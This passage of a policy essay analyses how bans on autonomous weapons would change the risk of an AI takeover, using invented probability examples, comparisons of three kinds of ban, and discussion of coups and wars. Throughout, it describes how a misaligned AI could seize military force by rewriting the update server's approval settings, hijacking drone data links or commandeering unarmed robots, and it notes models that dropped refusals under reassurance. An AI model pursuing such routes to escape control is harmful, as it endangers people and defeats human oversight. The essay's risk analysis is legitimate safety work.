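Suppose the states able to build autonomous weapons sign a treaty banning them and mostly obey it, though that looks unlikely after the Geneva conference. The treaty could at most remove the risk that the weapons add. In the earlier example, the risk of an AI takeover is 2.0 per cent if armed forces normalise autonomous killing, and even a perfect ban would only lower it to 1.25 per cent.

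### A proportional estimate

A real ban would probably remove only part of the 0.75-point difference. Suppose it covers half of the force that matters to a takeover, and states keep it to 80 per cent, meaning that they really give up four-fifths of what it covers. If the added risk falls in proportion:

risk removed = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3 percentage points

The risk of a takeover would then fall from 2.0 to 1.7 per cent. The coverage and compliance figures are invented, as are the figures they build on.

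The coverage figure is especially hard to estimate because a misaligned AI wouldn't be bound by the treaty. A government might set every drone to wait for a person's approval, but an AI that controlled the update server could change the setting back. For the takeover route, a drone should therefore count as covered only if an AI would find it hard to make the drone fire without approval. If the treaty only changed a software setting, states could obey it perfectly and it would still cover almost none of the force an AI could use in a takeover.

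### When one army is enough

The proportional estimate also assumes that removing half the weapons does half the good. This assumption could be badly wrong if an AI needs only one army. Suppose three powers each have an autonomous force, and a misaligned AI has a 50 per cent chance of being able to use each one, independently of the others. The chance that it could use none of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so the chance that it could use at least one is 87.5 per cent.

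If one power gives up its force, the chance falls only to 75 per cent. If two do, it is still 50 per cent, and it reaches zero only when all three give up theirs. The first power to comply removes 12.5 percentage points, the second 25 and the third 50.

If the 0.75-point added risk falls in proportion to these chances, compliance by two of the three powers removes about 0.32 points, less than the 0.5 points it would remove if each power's compliance removed a third of the risk. A treaty that leaves out one major military power could therefore reduce risk by less than its supporters expect, even if every member complied.

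The opposite happens if the AI needs several armies at once, as the table shows.

| Powers that give up their force | Chance of enough armies if the AI needs one | If it needs two | If it needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| One | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Two | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the AI needs all three armies, any one power could remove the whole danger by obeying the ban. But the AI probably needs fewer armies to protect only its data centres and accomplices than to defeat every other country.

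The three chances might not be independent either, just as drone fleets that share a flaw can all fail at once. If all three powers used copies of the same misaligned model, the chance could be 50 per cent whether one power or all three kept their weapons, so compliance by the first two would not reduce it.

The same problem arises within one army. An army that gives up 80 per cent of its 10,000 autonomous drones still has 2,000. This cut removes none of the risk if a hostile AI needs 1,000 drones, and all of it if the AI needs 5,000.

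### Three kinds of ban

States could ban weapons that target people, ban all autonomous attacks, or ban general models from directing weapons. The table shows what an army could still use under each ban. It leaves out the exceptions for missile defence that most proposals would allow.

| System | Ban on targeting people | Ban on all autonomous attack | Ban on general models directing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
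| Narrow drone that hunts soldiers by itself | No | No | Yes |
| Narrow drone that hunts tanks by itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| General model that sends drones orders an officer has approved | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervised drone that software could convert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General model that proposes targets to officers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unarmed robots | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ban on targeting people, which the ICRC wants, would most reduce the risk from cheap weapons for mass killing. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, a 2026 update from an organisation that advises donors, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at around $1,000. It also mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 75 per cent chance that such weapons would kill more than 50 people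 outside a military conflict before 2035.

But an army that obeyed this ban could still own thousands of drones that hunt tanks by themselves. To use them against people, an AI that commanded them would have to replace the description of a tank with that of a person, and ordinary security cameras already run software that recognises people. The ban would therefore slow a takeover attempt only a little, unless it also kept small anti-personnel drones out of the arsenal.

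A ban on all autonomous attack would also remove the autonomous weapons that hunt tanks. Armies would probably replace many of them with remotely piloted drones, which depend on a data link that a hostile AI could capture. This ban could therefore make an army's weapons easier to hijack in flight, although it would also keep more human operators at the controls, and they might notice a hijacking.

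The ban would also still let general models propose and rank targets in the command post, as Claude did in the Iran war. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into more kinds of military work, rather than autonomy itself. If they are right, a treaty on autonomous attack would regulate the older and better-understood part of the problem.

The third kind of ban would stop general models from sending orders to weapons or changing what the weapons attack, which is the connection that worries Khursheed and Turner. A misaligned model would then have to break into the drones' network and forge orders, as an outsider would. In the proportional estimate, if this ban covered 80 per cent of the force that matters, 50 per cent compliance by states would be enough to remove the same 0.3 points.

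Armies would also have to give up less equipment. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues point out in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Systems Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons can run on small onboard processors, without large models or data centres. An army could keep its Lancet-like drones and even its swarms. That might make governments more willing to agree, but it also means this ban would do little about the dangers of simple drones.

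States could also follow the wording of this ban and still defeat its purpose. An officer could copy a general model's orders into the console without reading them, or engineers could divide the model's job among several programs and call each one narrow. Vermeer and colleagues expect this kind of evasion even from legitimate robot makers, who might meet a rule's strict definition while sidestepping its intent. To work, the ban would have to cover any arrangement in which the model in effect decides what the weapons do.

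All three bans together would still leave the systems in the last three rows of the table. Of these, the unarmed robots could become the largest group. Vermeer and colleagues expect robots of all types, including driverless cars and drones, to far outnumber the US government's civilian and military workforce. An AI that hijacked enough of them might be able to use them in place of an army.

Kyle Bogosian, who has served in a field artillery unit, goes further in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that keeping autonomous weapons away from a very advanced AI would make little difference because it would have other tools. Neither his argument nor the chess comparison applies to a weaker AI that could win only with an army.

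Bogosian also thinks that a weapon able to reason as well as a soldier would be as suspicious of strange orders as a soldier is. That could help against an outside hacker, but Alt's tests make this look optimistic, because some models dropped a refusal when an operator reassured them. It wouldn't help if the weapon's own model was misaligned.

### What would change in a war

A ban on all autonomous attack would help most with wars that start by accident. In the earlier example of the disputed strait, if a person had to approve every shot, somebody might recognise the fishing boat's flare before anyone fired. Even if nobody did, the other side would need time to approve its reply, and a senior officer could use that time to call a halt.

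Both sides would have to obey the ban, because a force that waits for human approval could lose its drones to one that doesn't. Automatic missile defences would probably remain, but a gun that can only shoot down missiles is much less likely to spread a fight than a drone that attacks the launcher.

A ban on targeting people would barely reduce the danger in the strait, because the drones there attack other drones, ships and shore batteries. A ban on general models directing weapons wouldn't stop those drones from fighting either if they ran simple software. It would prevent a general model from ordering the strikes itself, as the models did in Payne's war games, but a president could still ask a model for advice and follow it.

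None of these bans would do much about the worry that governments start wars more readily when they don't risk their own soldiers. Bogosian points out that a remotely controlled vehicle protects soldiers as effectively as an autonomous one, so an army that lost its autonomous weapons could get much the same protection from piloted drones. For the same reason, the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found after the loss of a drone would survive a ban.

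It isn't clear that sparing soldiers would increase total deaths. Bogosian assumes that half of the people killed in wars are civilians. If machines replaced all the soldiers and each war killed as many civilians as before, the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose. In an undergraduate paper, he calculated that total casualties would rise only if governments regarded the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thinks total casualties could rise or fall.

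A ban on autonomous attack could prevent some very deadly accidents and still remove only a small amount of the existential risk from war, since humanity would probably recover from most wars. It might remove more risk indirectly, because a government that avoids a war also avoids the wartime haste that could lead it to put a poorly tested model in command.

### What would change in a coup

Someone planning a coup already intends to break the law, so a treaty wouldn't deter them much. It could still matter by affecting what equipment and people the army has on the day of the coup.

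Suppose a plotter wants to use 2,000 drones, and each operator can approve attacks for 20 of them. The plotter needs 100 willing operators. That is far fewer people than a few battalions, but any one of the operators could report the plot. If each had a 2 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would report it would be about 13 per cent. With fully autonomous drones, the plotter wouldn't need these operators.

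This protection is weak if a technician can remove the approval requirement with a software update, because the plotter then needs the technician's cooperation instead of the operators'. A physical interlock would be better, because bypassing it would take many technicians, any of whom could refuse or warn somebody.

Of the three bans, the one on general models would help least here, because a plotter could use drones with narrow software. The ban on targeting people would take away the weapons best suited to attacking crowds and rival politicians, unless the plotter could quickly reprogram other drones to target people.

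Several of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes need no autonomous weapons at first. A president could replace officials with AI systems that obey only the president, then use them for surveillance, censorship and propaganda until opposition becomes impossible. A treaty banning autonomous weapons would do nothing to stop this, even if states obeyed it. It would also do little to stop an AI company from designing new weapons in secret, because that work would begin outside any arsenal known to inspectors.

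Forethought's remedies address the problem more directly. Besides dividing control of military AI, it recommends that independent groups check models for secret loyalties and that suppliers build in some limits on use that a leader can't remove alone. It also suggests that leaders may only think about seizing power when they see a clear opportunity. A country could adopt these remedies without waiting for Russia or anyone else to agree.

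### A trial run for governing advanced AI

Some supporters of a treaty think its main value would be as practice for a later agreement on advanced AI. With both autonomous weapons and advanced AI, states may cut corners on safety because they fear coming second, governments keep much of the work secret, and systems may behave in ways their owners can't predict or stop. Unlike early systems, which are dangerous because they make mistakes, later ones could be dangerous because they are so capable.

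According to this argument, states will need methods and institutions for agreeing on limits with their rivals, and these won't just appear when someone builds a dangerous AI. Existing bodies that set rules for AI often leave out military uses to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the hardest cases. Autonomous weapons are unpopular with the public and with many AI researchers, which should make them an easier place to start. If states agreed to bar machines from making some decisions, they would have an example to build on.

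Bogosian replies that a ban would give up useful experience, because armed forces are a good place to learn how to build safe AI. Military equipment is generally tougher than civilian equipment, and machines that kill would attract scrutiny from ethics panels and international watchdogs. He expects safety and reliability requirements to be stricter in the military than anywhere else, and thinks the resulting standards could spread to other AI systems.

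Supporters of a treaty can answer that hardly anyone proposes to ban every autonomous military system, so engineers could still learn from missile defences, unarmed vehicles and weapons that attack only other machines. Bogosian also expects strict testing, but that looks less likely after Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office. Even where the testing is good, the results may be classified and never reach the AI companies that could learn from them.

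The argument from precedent also has problems. The claim that autonomous weapons are an easy place to start was more convincing before they became important in Ukraine and the Pentagon announced a command for them. It is also unclear how much anyone would learn about advanced AI from a weapons treaty. The landmine treaty restricted a simple kind of autonomous weapon, but it is hard to name anything people learned from it about controlling AI. If states openly broke a weapons treaty, governments could even conclude that agreements on AI don't work.

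A rough calculation shows how large the effect on later agreements would have to be. Suppose that a later agreement on advanced AI would halve the remaining 1.7 per cent risk of takeover, which would remove 0.85 percentage points. If the weapons treaty made that agreement 2 percentage points more likely, its value as a precedent would be:

0.02 × 0.85 = 0.017 percentage points

That is small compared with the 0.3 points that the ban removes directly in the proportional estimate. To match that, the precedent would have to make the later agreement about 35 percentage points more likely. But if the remaining risk were 10 per cent, the same 2-point increase in the agreement's likelihood would remove 0.1 points of risk. Someone who thinks the overall danger is high and that the ban itself would do little has good reason to care mostly about the precedent.

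### What a ban might cost

A ban could drive some of the work into secret programmes, where fewer people would test the systems. In the three-power example, suppose secrecy raises the chance that a misaligned AI could use a power's army from 50 to 70 per cent. If one power cheats and the other two comply, the chance that the AI could use at least one army is 70 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent without a ban. If two powers cheat, the chance rises to 91 per cent, which is worse than with no ban. The case for a ban therefore depends on cheating being fairly rare and on how much worse secret programmes would be.

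States might also abandon the ban suddenly. Scharre described to Rodriguez the pressure to match a faster enemy, and that pressure would be greatest when an army was losing. A state that had kept its drones under supervision could switch thousands of them to autonomous mode overnight. Its officers would have little experience of how the drones behaved without supervision, whereas an army that had used them that way for years would know some of their faults. A ban that lasted until the first major war could therefore concentrate the danger in the weeks when people were least able to notice it.

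Slowing conversion would reduce this danger and also make the drones less useful to a misaligned AI. Keeping general models disconnected from the weapons would help too, because engineers would need time to build the connections. But a state might want autonomous forces to defend itself against a rogue AI, and slow conversion would leave it without them for the first days of an attack.

Campaigning for a ban also takes effort that could go to other work. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* advises donors not to focus on a legally binding ban, which Founders Pledge considers less achievable than other measures. The report instead recommends research on how military AI could lead to war between great powers, and confidence-building measures among the states most likely to use it, perhaps starting with talks between two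 of them. It also covers risks from software that warns of attacks or advises commanders, which most proposed weapons bans would not restrict.

Founders Pledge's main example is the commitment by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep people in control of nuclear launches. It helped fund earlier talks between Americans and Chinese, so it has an interest in giving such talks credit, and nobody can show that the leaders would have acted differently without them. Still, the two leaders made their commitment while more than a hundred states were failing to agree on a treaty. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also reject a ban as unrealistic, because there are already too many of these weapons and armies find them too useful. They favour limits on how armies develop and use the weapons.

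The alternative that matters most to existential risk is work on AI development itself, such as testing models for misalignment before anyone deploys them. Suppose a campaign has a 10 per cent chance of producing a ban that removes 0.3 percentage points of risk, an expected reduction of 0.03 points. Work on AI development could achieve the same by reducing the chance of a takeover attempt from 5 to 4.925 per cent, which would lower the overall risk from 2.0 to 1.97 per cent. If the same people and money could do better than that by making AI systems safer, the campaign would be a poor use of them, at least for reducing existential risk.

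Work on a ban may not draw on the same people as work on AI safety. An expert on the law of war can't easily switch to studying neural networks, and many donors who care about civilian deaths wouldn't otherwise fund AI safety. Competition for people is sharper within governments, where few officials understand both AI and arms control. A ban on general models directing weapons would make the best use of those officials' time, because they would have to learn how to check what a model is connected to and who can change its instructions, which governments would also need to do to supervise advanced AI outside the armed forces.
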